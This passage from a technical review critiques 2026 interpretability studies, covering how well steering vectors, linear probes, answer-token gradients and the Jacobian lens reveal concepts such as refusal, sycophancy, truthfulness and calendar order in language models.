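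Both mismatches also appear in the original CAA results, so they are less likely to be artefacts of Gao's judges. There, the refusal vector barely changed the ratings of the 7B model's free replies, and adding the sycophancy vector to the 13B model lowered the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.63 to 0.60.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* found that steering vectors controlled the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of free-text summaries, although high steering strengths consistently degraded the summaries. If the goal is to control free text, it makes sense to measure success in free text.

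### Finding the concept from whole responses

Researchers can also avoid answer letters when they decide where in the model to intervene. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, looked for attention heads that influence a whole response. In one of their tasks, two prompts ask what time is, one in prose and the other in verse, and the model writes a full answer to each. The researchers then run the model on the prose prompt but replace one head's output with its output from the verse prompt. They score the head by

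log P(verse answer | prose prompt, replaced head) − log P(prose answer | prose prompt, replaced head)

A high score means that the replacement makes the verse answer more likely relative to the prose answer. They score every head and steer only the highest-ranked ones. To save computation, they also tried a gradient approximation, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability ratio between the two answers by the change in the head's output. This resembles the answer-token gradient, but it covers every token of two long responses and is used only to choose the heads. In most experiments, the steering vector comes from the heads' average outputs.

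The researchers compared selecting heads by response with selecting them by probe or at random, testing each method on refusal, sycophancy and verse. Success rates are averages over 120 combinations of intervention strength and number of heads, including poor ones. For inducing refusal in Qwen-14B with difference-of-means vectors, selection by response succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 20% for probes and 25% for random heads. Probes sometimes did better. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with scaled averages to make Qwen write verse, probe selection succeeded 45% of the time and selection by response 20%. Probes also did slightly better for refusal in OLMo-13B, at 58% compared with 55%.

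Whole responses have no option letters to confuse with the concept, but they differ in other incidental ways. The two answers about time differ in wording as well as style. In the refusal task, planting a bomb differs from planting a flower in topic as well as harm. A head could therefore score well by passing on one of these other differences. To test for this, as relabelling does for option letters, one could keep the selected heads and vectors fixed while changing the topic, wording or language in which the concept appears.

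## Probe comparisons: where internal readouts and answer tokens disagree

Researchers can also test an answer token by comparing it with a probe that reads the same property from a hidden state in the same run. If the probe recovers the property on questions the model answers wrongly, the answer token is a poor guide to what the model represents. In their clinical study, Liu and colleagues found that probes recovered which error the prompt had described as worse, although the model's answers mostly did not reflect it. The strength of such evidence depends on what the probe has learned and whether the model uses that information.

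### A near-perfect probe beside chance-level answers

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested nine instruction-tuned models on 80 yes/no questions from CLADDER, a benchmark of causal reasoning. Each prompt stipulated facts that contradicted common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer followed from the prompt, regardless of what is true in the real world. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They trained it only on questions whose facts agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to the 80 test questions.

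The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' Yes/No answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. The gap was about as large at 72 billion parameters as at 7 billion. It also appeared in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe was right 99.4% of the time and the answers 48.7%, so instruction tuning doesn't explain it.

Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer that the evidence supports but revert to common sense when they reply. The data fit the second claim poorly. A model that always gave the commonsense answer would score 0% on the questions where the evidence and common sense conflict, but the observed score was about 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also scored only 53.7% on the questions where the two agree, and two of the models answered "Yes" to every question. The answer token failed in this experiment mostly because it carried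 little information about the question.

The probe's label has a weakness too, because it is partly confounded with the format of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge. They paired each question about whether one thing causes another with the same question in the opposite direction, so a probe might detect, for example, the order in which the question names the two variables. The two measures also seem to have covered different sets of questions. The probe's accuracy of 99.4% is impossible with 80 items but corresponds to 159 out of 160, so its score probably counts both questions in each pair.

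To address the confound, they wrote six families of controlled questions that separate direct causation from a common cause and from mere correlation. They say this test supports their claim about what the models encode more than the original probe does. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the Yes/No answers were both right on all 24 questions in every family, so the better-controlled test supports the probe but does not reproduce the disagreement.

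The wording of the answer options made a large difference. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose between the two directions of causation, labelled A and B, it was right on at least 98.8% of items. The correct option was always A, so a preference for that letter could have produced this score. Such a preference can't have been constant across versions, because the model was right less than 40% of the time in another version where A stood for "Yes, c causes e" and was again always correct. Without swapping the letters, we can't tell how much of the first score reflects causal direction.

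### What shuffled labels rule out

A standard objection to all such results is that a probe may detect information the model never uses. A more basic concern is that the probe may not have detected anything meaningful. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so a probe trained on few examples can fit almost any labels, including meaningless ones.

A shuffled-label control helps test whether a probe's accuracy comes from memorising its training items. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with random labels, then subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is called selectivity. If it is small, the real probe's accuracy may come from memorisation.

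Ding and Zhang gave each pairing of a cause and an effect a random label and repeated this 20 times. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the control probes averaged 68.0% and the real probe scored 99.4%, a selectivity of 31.4 percentage points. The control probes could score above the 50% expected from random labels by memorizing some of them, because 13 of the 31 pairings occurred in both the training and the test questions.

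The result makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't remove the confound with question format. In the control, both directions of a question shared one random label, so a cue about the order of the variables couldn't help the probe. With the real labels, the same cue could have helped a great deal, so a probe that read only the question's format would also have high selectivity.

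Testing the probe on new wording addresses this problem more directly. Probes trained and tested on the same phrasing were at least 96.3% accurate for each of five phrasings, but probes trained on one phrasing and tested on another averaged 67.2%, and some combinations were at chance. Transfer to CounterBench, a benchmark with invented words, reached 84.4% and 91.3% on its two subsets at layer 24, but 50.6% and 60.6% at layer 16. The models may represent causal direction differently depending on the phrasing, or each probe may be detecting features of its own template.

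### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Interventions such as amnesic probing address the objection about use. Ding and Zhang tried three interventions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all at layer 27.

The first intervention removed the main direction along which paired questions differ. This reduced the divergence between the next-token distributions for the two questions in a pair by 96.3% on 30 pairs, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The result is weak evidence that the model uses this direction, because the intervention was at layer 27, which the paper identifies as the last transformer block. Almost nothing remains to be computed after that layer, so removing the main difference between two states there makes the outputs similar almost by construction. LEACE, a method that erases all linearly readable information about the label, reduced the divergence by only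 21.6%, so most of the divergence did not depend on the information that a linear probe could read.

In the second intervention, they changed only the state's component along this direction. Accuracy moved by at most 2.5 percentage points.

For 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the third replaced the whole final state with the state from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. The model then answered 57.1% of the 42 correctly, compared with 31.0% when the replacement came from a random question. But if only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow this state, the patched model repeats its answer to the question the state came from. The 57.1% would then measure how often that answer happened to be right for the other question, and would not be evidence that the model had encoded the right answer to the question it got wrong.

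Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for a representation of whether an outcome is open or settled, which should affect choices about risk. In people, losses that are still open ("paper" losses) tend to increase later risk-taking, while settled losses tend to reduce it. They wrote matched scenarios that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and computed the difference between the mean hidden states of the two groups at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B.

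This direction, built from 756 pairs, ranked the settled scenario above the open one in 91.1% of held-out validation pairs. On prompts that asked for a wager or an investment risk, the figure was 80.6%. On the corresponding prompts from another source, the figures were 92.9% and 75.0%, but those sets had only 28 and 12 pairs.

Steering had almost no effect on the model's choice of wager (1 to 1,000 Swiss francs) or risk level (1 to 5). At every steering strength, the median change in both was zero. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when the researchers added the direction, but it also rose by 12 when they subtracted it. Within matched pairs, a larger difference along the direction did not predict a larger difference in the wager (r = 0.072) or in the risk level (r = 0.001).

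The researchers also asked the model whether each scenario was REALIZED or PAPER and compared the probabilities of the two labels. Accuracy was 52.0%, close to chance, because the model strongly favoured PAPER. The hidden states separated the two kinds of scenario well, so measuring only the answer tokens would have missed the distinction. Some of these prompts repeated the instruction by mistake, so the researchers treat the result as a diagnostic only.

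The steering result has several possible explanations. The model may encode the status of the outcome without using it for wagers, which would fit its failure to reproduce the human pattern when prompted. The researchers steered only the final token at one layer, so steering at another layer or token position might work. Steering also disrupted some replies, and only about 480 of the 648 prompts yielded usable comparisons. The experiment does show that, for this direction, accurate reading does not guarantee an effect on behaviour.

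### One direction to detect and another to steer

Even when a model uses a property, the best direction for detecting it may be a poor one for changing it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case in which one direction did both. When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma 2 2B normally opens with three backticks, which mark a block of code, instead of the opening brace of the data. The direction was the unembedding vector of the brace minus that of the backticks.

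This vector separated the states that led to the two formats. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the backticks on all 32 test queries and left the answers correct. None of 100 random directions or 10 differences between unrelated tokens had this effect.

The vector is also the last-layer answer-token gradient for these two tokens, apart from its length and the final normalisation. It works here because the behaviour is a choice between two opening tokens, so the researchers only need to control the output. A direction built from the mean hidden states of the two formats was nearly perpendicular to it. This second direction also distinguishes the formats, but the angle between the two directions is weak evidence about which one represents "format", since many directions can separate the same two groups.

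The result was different for hallucination, which the researchers tested by asking about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. The difference between the groups' mean states also did so, but adding this difference to the model's states made it refuse less often and invent more answers. The difference had a cosine of −0.06 with a refusal direction built from the unembedding vectors of words such as "No" and "cannot".

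A second detection direction, built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus confident ones such as "The", had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. The researchers treat this small positive value as a stable property of language models, because it lay between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. The word lists alone could account for much of it. "I" is on the positive side of both lists and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the unembedding vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the overlap would give

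cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The title's "failed control" also overstates the result for this second direction. The failure is much clearer for the direction built from activations. Adding the second direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. In a small comparison on 20 invented entities, it raised refusals from 60% to 85%, while the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it raised them to 80%.

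### Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

The mismatch has a general statistical explanation. Suppose the means of two groups of hidden states differ by 1 along each of two axes, and the variance within each group is 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The difference of means is (1, 1). The best linear probe divides each component by its variance, giving (1, 1/9), because a noisy axis is a less reliable guide to the group. If later layers use only the second axis, a step of length one along the difference of means moves the state 0.71 along that axis, while a step of the same length along the probe moves it only 0.11.

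Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined the whole range between these two directions. They used

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

scaled to length one, where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives nearly the difference of means, while a small one corrects more strongly for noise. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions, and the concepts were truthfulness and sentiment.

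Stronger steering usually changes more of the output, so they compared directions at strengths that changed next-token predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They measured steering without option letters, using the margin between the likelihoods of the true answer and the best false one for truthfulness, and the odds of positive over negative words for sentiment.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when λ was close to the average variance within the groups, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the difference of means, the AUC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the difference of means. The best setting for steering was also closer to the difference of means than the best setting for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

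For truthfulness, the best probe changed the answer margin by only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, but for sentiment it worked about as well. An intermediate direction did better than both methods, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same texts.

These results make the failure of a probe's vector to steer a model weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the probe may have ignored the noisy part of the state that later layers use. The results also give no reason to prefer an answer-token gradient as a concept direction, since the difference of means is computed from contrasting texts without any answer logit.

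### Comparing a probe with the answer-token gradient

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, directly compared a probe with answer-token gradients. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They then decomposed each hidden state with a 16,384-feature sparse autoencoder.

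They ranked the features by the dot product of each feature's direction and the probe, and separately by the average size of the gradient of logit("True") − logit("False") with respect to the feature's activity. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.61 expected by chance, but the other 88 in each list were different.

Next, they removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer changed. The "shared" features rank highly in both lists. The last selection method weights a feature's alignment with the probe by how active the feature is.

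| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Shared | 12.1% |
| Aligned with the probe and active | 17.6% |

The gradient ranking did poorly because it ignores activity. To first order, removing a feature changes the logit difference by the feature's activity multiplied by its gradient, so removing a feature with a large gradient but no activity has no effect. Alignment with the probe also ignores activity. Neither ranking alone is a good guide to which features determined the answers, but information from the probe became useful once the researchers took activity into account.

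Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model's output depended on it. It is less clear whether this direction represents the truth of the statement or only support for the word "True". In one run, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before any intervention. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 33.0%. A re-encoding test that swapped the meanings of the two words would help distinguish these explanations.

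A dictionary of features can also be used to judge steering vectors. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026) claims that steering vectors fail to recover known concept features. A failed match counts against a vector only if the dictionary has the right features. This requires that hidden states are sums of a limited number of fixed directions, and that the concept corresponds to one or a few of them. If the concept is spread over many entries, or lies in the part of the state that the dictionary doesn't reproduce, a valid concept direction may match no single feature. This is a practical concern because the dictionary that Tiwari and colleagues used left a normalised squared error of 0.21.

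### The Answer-Basin hypothesis

The comparisons so far have treated the probe, but not the output, as a reliable measure of the concept. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) question the probe's reliability in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that probes and steering vectors for concepts such as correctness, safety and social bias mostly track the probability the model assigns to an answer.

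An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, such as every chain of reasoning that ends in "12", and its mass is their total probability. According to the hypothesis, the hidden state at the end of an answer reflects that answer's mass relative to the alternatives, and the state before the answer reflects how concentrated the distribution is. Yu and colleagues measure concentration as the sum of the squared masses. Masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.54, while four equal masses give 0.25.

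In one test, the researchers trained a linear probe only on wrong answers. For each of 100 questions, they took the wrong answers to which the model assigned the highest and lowest probability. They trained the probe to tell which was which, using the hidden state at the end of the answer's text. They then used the probe to choose among all the options on new questions. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the probe and length-corrected cloze scoring each chose the right answer.

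| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, probe | SafetyBench, cloze | SafetyBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

The probe was trained without correctness labels, so they can't explain its success. But cloze scoring is a weak baseline. The probability masses in the probe's training data came from prompts that listed the options under letters, which lets the model compare them. The probe may have learned to predict those better-informed preferences from the text of an answer. The accuracy of the letter scores would be a more informative baseline.

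The test also can't separate probability from plausibility. If the model represents how well an answer fits the question, a probable wrong answer will usually fit better than an improbable one, and the right answer will often fit best. A probe for fit would then give the same result, and the answer's probability could be a consequence of that fit.

### Reversing the link between correctness and probability

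Yu and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on two sets of accurately labeled questions. In the first set, the model assigned the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and in the second, a lower probability. On the same test questions, probes trained on the first set were more accurate than cloze scoring, and probes trained on the second were less accurate. This held for all four models on three datasets.

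This is good evidence that correctness probes can pick up probability, but weaker evidence that they pick up nothing else. In the second selection, improbable answers were always correct and probable ones always incorrect, so a probe could separate them using probability alone. The experiment shows what a probe learns when two properties are completely confounded, much as steering vectors learn letters when every training prompt uses the same lettering. It doesn't show that the model lacks a separate representation of correctness.

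The steering test used Gemma-3-4B. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, then added this fixed vector to the hidden states on new questions. On both BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, steering favoured whichever answer had already been more probable, even when it was wrong.

This result matters to anyone using such a vector to make a model more accurate, because the vector fails on the questions where help is most needed. The reason for the failure is less certain. The researchers built the vector only from questions on which the right answer was also the more probable one, so it combined correctness and probability from the start. An intervention that sharpened the output distribution in general would have a similar effect. For example, multiplying every logit by 1.1 would change log-odds of 1 to 1.1 and log-odds of −1 to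 −1.1, favouring whichever answer was already ahead. Repeating the test with random vectors of equal length, and with vectors built from questions on which the wrong answer was more probable, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Where the answer probabilities come from

For the multiple-choice datasets, Yu and colleagues calculate an answer's mass from the logit of its option letter. They prove that the letters' logits rank the answers in the same order as the basin masses. The proof is correct, but the result follows from their definitions. They count only continuations that begin with a valid letter, and they define the answer as whatever that letter stands for in the prompt. This assumes that the letter is the model's answer, which the behavioural tests had to establish. The calculation excludes replies in which the model would have explained itself first or rejected all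 the options.

The researchers average each answer's logit over different orders of the options, but acknowledge that interactions between position and content can remain. Their bound on the resulting error doesn't show how large the error is in real models. If a model doesn't bind letters to answers, the procedure would still return masses, but they wouldn't reflect a real preference.

The results aren't circular despite this dependence on letters, because the probes read hidden states from prompts that contained the question and one answer but no letters. On ARC-Challenge, the probes trained on wrong answers identified which of two new answers had more mass 80% to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. The letter scores must therefore reflect something about the answers' content that is present even without the letters.

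The experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, avoid the assumption by sampling full solutions and counting the final answers. The researchers drew 64 solutions per question and trained a probe to predict, from the end of the prompt, how concentrated the answers would be. Given two new questions, the probe correctly identified which would have more concentrated answers 74.8% to 78.2% of the time, depending on the model. This supports the first part of the hypothesis without using option letters, although a representation of the question's difficulty could produce the same result.

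They also repeated the reversal experiment with sampled answers. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they sampled 128 solutions per question and had a probe choose one. The probe trained on questions where the right answer was the most common chose a correct solution for 78.7% of 188 test questions. The probe trained on questions where the right answer was the least common did so for 70.7%, a difference of 15 questions. The direction of the difference agrees with the hypothesis, but the second probe still usually chose correctly. Random choice would often succeed on questions that the model mostly gets right, so the 70.7% doesn't show how much the probe had learned about correctness. In four other models, the first kind of probe again did better, but in Gemma-3-4B both kinds beat the baseline.

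The two strongest results for the hypothesis come from the test with wrong answers only and the steering test. Neither test was run with sampled answers, so both results still depend on option letters. If the hypothesis also holds for sampled answers, a correctness probe and an answer token would both measure the model's preference among answers, so the probe would not be an independent check on the token. The probe's near-perfect performance on the causal questions would then need another explanation, because a probe that tracked the model's Yes/No preference would have repeated the model's mistakes.

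## Studies in which output probabilities do track concepts

Option labels are a poor test of whether outputs can reveal concepts, because their meaning changes with each prompt. Two studies from 2026 used words such as "Wednesday" and "spider", which mean the same thing in almost every prompt. Both found close links between a model's outputs and the concepts in its hidden states, and they are the best evidence that concepts can be read from outputs.

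### Weekdays in hidden states and outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Their 49 prompts combined seven starting days with steps of one to seven days. At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the hidden state at layer 28 of 32 and the probability of each day's name. They summed the probabilities of each name's spelling variants and grouped all other tokens into one more entry, so the distribution also includes the probability that falls outside the answers.

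Next, they reduced the hidden states to the 64 directions in which they varied most, averaged the states of all prompts with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same for the output distributions after taking the square root of each probability. The distance between two distributions p and q is then

d(p, q) = (1/√2) · √(Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

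which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Both curves run through the days in calendar order. The outputs show this order because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on the days next to it. In the hidden states, the researchers took the order from each day's angle around the loop rather than supplying it themselves.

They repeated the procedure for months, letters of the alphabet and ages. In the alphabet task, "O" stands for the letter O in every prompt, so the letters are not option labels. The table gives the correlations with distance along the output curve.

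| Answers | Distance along the hidden-state curve | Straight-line distance between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, but the highest correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Suppose the hidden states for the letters were equally far apart, with no trace of alphabetical order. A curve drawn through them in alphabetical order would still be about three times as long from C to F as from C to D, and so would the output curve. The two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly because the researchers drew both curves in the same order, which for letters and ages was the known order.

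Straight-line distances between hidden states don't depend on how the curve is drawn, but for three of the tasks the comparison also included points taken from the curve. The comparison for ages used only the averages, so its correlation of 0.36 is modest but more direct evidence that the states for similar ages lie closer together.

### From hidden states to outputs and back

To test whether this geometry affects the output, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the last token with 50 successive points on a path between two days' averages. When the path followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. When it followed a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. Near the middle of some straight paths, the tokens that were not answers had more probability in total than any single answer.

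For weekdays, the outputs' total deviation from the natural output curve was 0.34 when steering along the hidden-state curve and 0.93 when steering in a straight line. Across the four tasks, steering in a straight line produced 2.8 times as much deviation on average.

Part of this result follows from the method. The curve passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, and inserting one of these states so late in the network should make the model answer with that day. Steering along a curve that passes through the days in a shuffled order would show how much the calendar order contributes. The two kinds of steering also differed in how much of the hidden state they replaced. Straight-line steering replaced all of it, while curve steering replaced only 64 components and left the rest unchanged.

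The reverse experiment is closer to the use of answer-token gradients. The researchers took a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce it, using a straight line as the initial guess. They measured how closely the resulting path followed the curve of natural hidden states, where an R² of 1 is a perfect match. For weekdays, R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. It was 0.75 against 0.32 for months, 0.78 against 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

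This is good evidence that output sensitivities can help locate the states a model normally uses. A full distribution also constrains the search more than a single logit difference, which can fix only one dimension of a small change in the hidden state. Eight probabilities that sum to one can fix up to seven. That would still leave thousands of dimensions free, and the researchers recovered the curve from the outputs only after using measurements of the hidden states to narrow the search to the 32 directions in which natural states vary most.

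Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that the original method requires researchers to supply each prompt's correct answer and specify whether the curve should be open or closed. They trained a network without this information to map hidden states to points whose distances match those between the output distributions. On the same four tasks, steering with this map gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability as the better of the two earlier methods. The outputs along the way were more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. With small sets of answers, output distances therefore contain enough information about the answers' order to guide steering, although researchers still have to choose the answer words.

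All of these experiments used a late layer, which Wurgaft and colleagues chose so that the model would have finished computing the answer. The results concern the day the model is about to name, not the starting day or the number of steps. They acknowledge that their concepts appear directly in the output, and that the approach still needs to be tested on more abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy.

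### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model uses without saying them. At each layer, their Jacobian lens gives a token with unembedding vector u the direction

v = J̄ᵀu, where J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at position t, and h_final(t′) is the final state at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Including later positions lets the direction stand for a word the model might say later. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by J̄, apply the usual final normalisation and unembedding, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

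This direction has the same form as an answer-token gradient, except that it concerns one token and uses an average Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to express a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt.

Averaging affects content words differently from option labels. In the toy model, the gradient was (2m, 5), and averaging over the two letterings removed the concept because m changed sign. For a content word such as "white", m is +1 in nearly every prompt, so the average stays at (2, 5) and keeps the concept. It also keeps any tendency to promote the word itself, which may be larger. To separate the two, researchers need tasks in which the model uses a concept but outputs a different word.

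### Concepts the model uses but does not say

One such prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". If the directions only promoted words, the swap would have made "ant" more likely, so the change to "6" is evidence that they carry meaning.

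On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the direction for the intermediate concept made the answer that fits the new concept rank first in 70% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for a concept such as "spider" might still contain some of the direction for the answer, "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers' directions at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

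They also built probes for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. Each probe was the average hidden state over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, minus the average over all concepts. They split each probe into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers kept the concept's lens components at their original values.

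In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a small part of the steering vector also produced nearly all of its effect, but that effect followed the answer letter, whereas here it follows what the concept implies. Swapping "France" for "China" also changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

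In another example, the prompt included a series of earlier choices between the option labels A and B, ending in A, and whether the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to choose again. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", depending on the outcome, and swapping the directions for these words reversed the model's choice of letter. These directions revealed a strategy that the letter alone would not have shown. However, because the series ended in A, "repeat" meant A and "switch" meant B. Ending the series in B would test whether the effect follows the strategy or the letter.

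The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens covers only concepts that fit into one token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network. A concept's absence from the lens's output is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

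The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They spared the directions for tokens the model was already likely to output, which probably included the option letters. In the most extensive version, accuracy fell to near zero on the questions with an intermediate step but hardly changed on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore do well on lettered questions without most of the content the lens detects, so a correct letter is weak evidence that the model used that content.

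### Pain, pleasure and two digits

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, used digits as answer tokens. They told Gemma-2-9B-it to pick 1, 2 or 3 in a game where it earned as many points as the number it picked. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause pain, and others added a feeling of pleasure, with the intensity given as a number or in words. The main measure was the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3".

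They did not reassign the digits. Pain always went with 3, and according to most of the paper, pleasure always went with 2. The description of the prompt format conflicts with this, because it says that the pleasure prompts were the same as the pain prompts with only the word "pain" replaced, which would attach pleasure to 3. A preliminary test with sampled replies gave these results:

| Prompt | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
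|---|---|---|
| Points only | 0% | 100% |
| Pain, as a number | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain, in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure, as a number | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure, in words | 0.25% | 99.25% |

The model nearly always chose "2", both to avoid pain and when the prompt offered a numerical amount of pleasure, so one can't tell from the digit which of the two it was responding to. If the prompts that described pleasure in words did attach it to 3, the last row would mean only that the model chose the option that offered both points and pleasure.

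Bianco and Shiller also compared two steering directions, both applied to the last token at layer 15 of 42. The first was the average state for pleasure prompts minus the average state for pain prompts, and the second was the unembedding vector of "2" minus that of "3". At the highest strength, adding the first direction raised the logit difference by 0.94, and subtracting it lowered the difference by 1.56. Adding the second raised the difference by 49.8, and subtracting it lowered the difference by 59.2.

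The researchers included the second direction only to check that their interventions worked. It is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about pain or pleasure, and its large effect on the answer shows that such effects can be misleading. The first direction is a better candidate for the concept, although its effect was negligible at low strengths and reversed at layer 13. It may reflect only the words "pain" and "pleasure" in the prompts.

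Bianco and Shiller leave counterbalancing the prompts and reassigning the symbols to future work. Swapping the digits would also change the points, because each digit is both an option's label and its number of points. A cleaner version would give the options neutral labels and state the points separately.

### Whether similar words could explain the agreement

Content words avoid the problem of changing labels, but words with related meanings may have similar unembedding vectors. This similarity alone could make hidden states and outputs agree.

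Suppose the unembedding vectors for the days of the week all have length 1, and the dot product of "Wednesday" with "Thursday" is 0.8 and with "Saturday" 0.6. Suppose also that when the answer is Wednesday, the final state is 10 times the vector for "Wednesday", and likewise for the other days. The logits of Wednesday, Thursday and Saturday are then 10, 8 and 6, so Thursday gets about 7.4 times as much probability as Saturday. The distance from the Wednesday state is 6.3 to the Thursday state and 8.9 to the Saturday state. Wednesday is therefore closer to Thursday than to Saturday in both the hidden states and the outputs, even though this model has stored nothing about the calendar except similarities between words.

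The same objection applies to lists of words from the Jacobian lens, because words with similar unembedding vectors also tend to have similar lens directions. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The model might represent each of these concepts separately, or a single direction might score highly for several related words. The objection is weaker for the swaps, since a resemblance between "spider" and "ant" doesn't explain why swapping them changes the answer to "6".

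The best control in Manifold Steering is an experiment in which the prompt itself determines which words are neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues placed arbitrary nouns such as "film" and "rain" on a grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, each next to the previous one on the grid, from which it had to learn the arrangement. Steering along one axis shifted the model's predictions from word to word in order along that axis, with little change along the other.

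They repeated the experiment with 81 nouns arranged on the surface of a cylinder, and the model put more than 80% of its probability on valid neighbours. Distances along the fitted surfaces correlated at 0.99, but the researchers had fitted those surfaces using the true positions. The straight-line distances between the average hidden states are more convincing, because they didn't depend on those positions and still correlated with the output distances at 0.81. The nouns were arranged arbitrarily, so similarities in the vocabulary are unlikely to explain the agreement. This supports the claim that outputs and hidden states can share a structure, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement for weekdays comes from the vocabulary.

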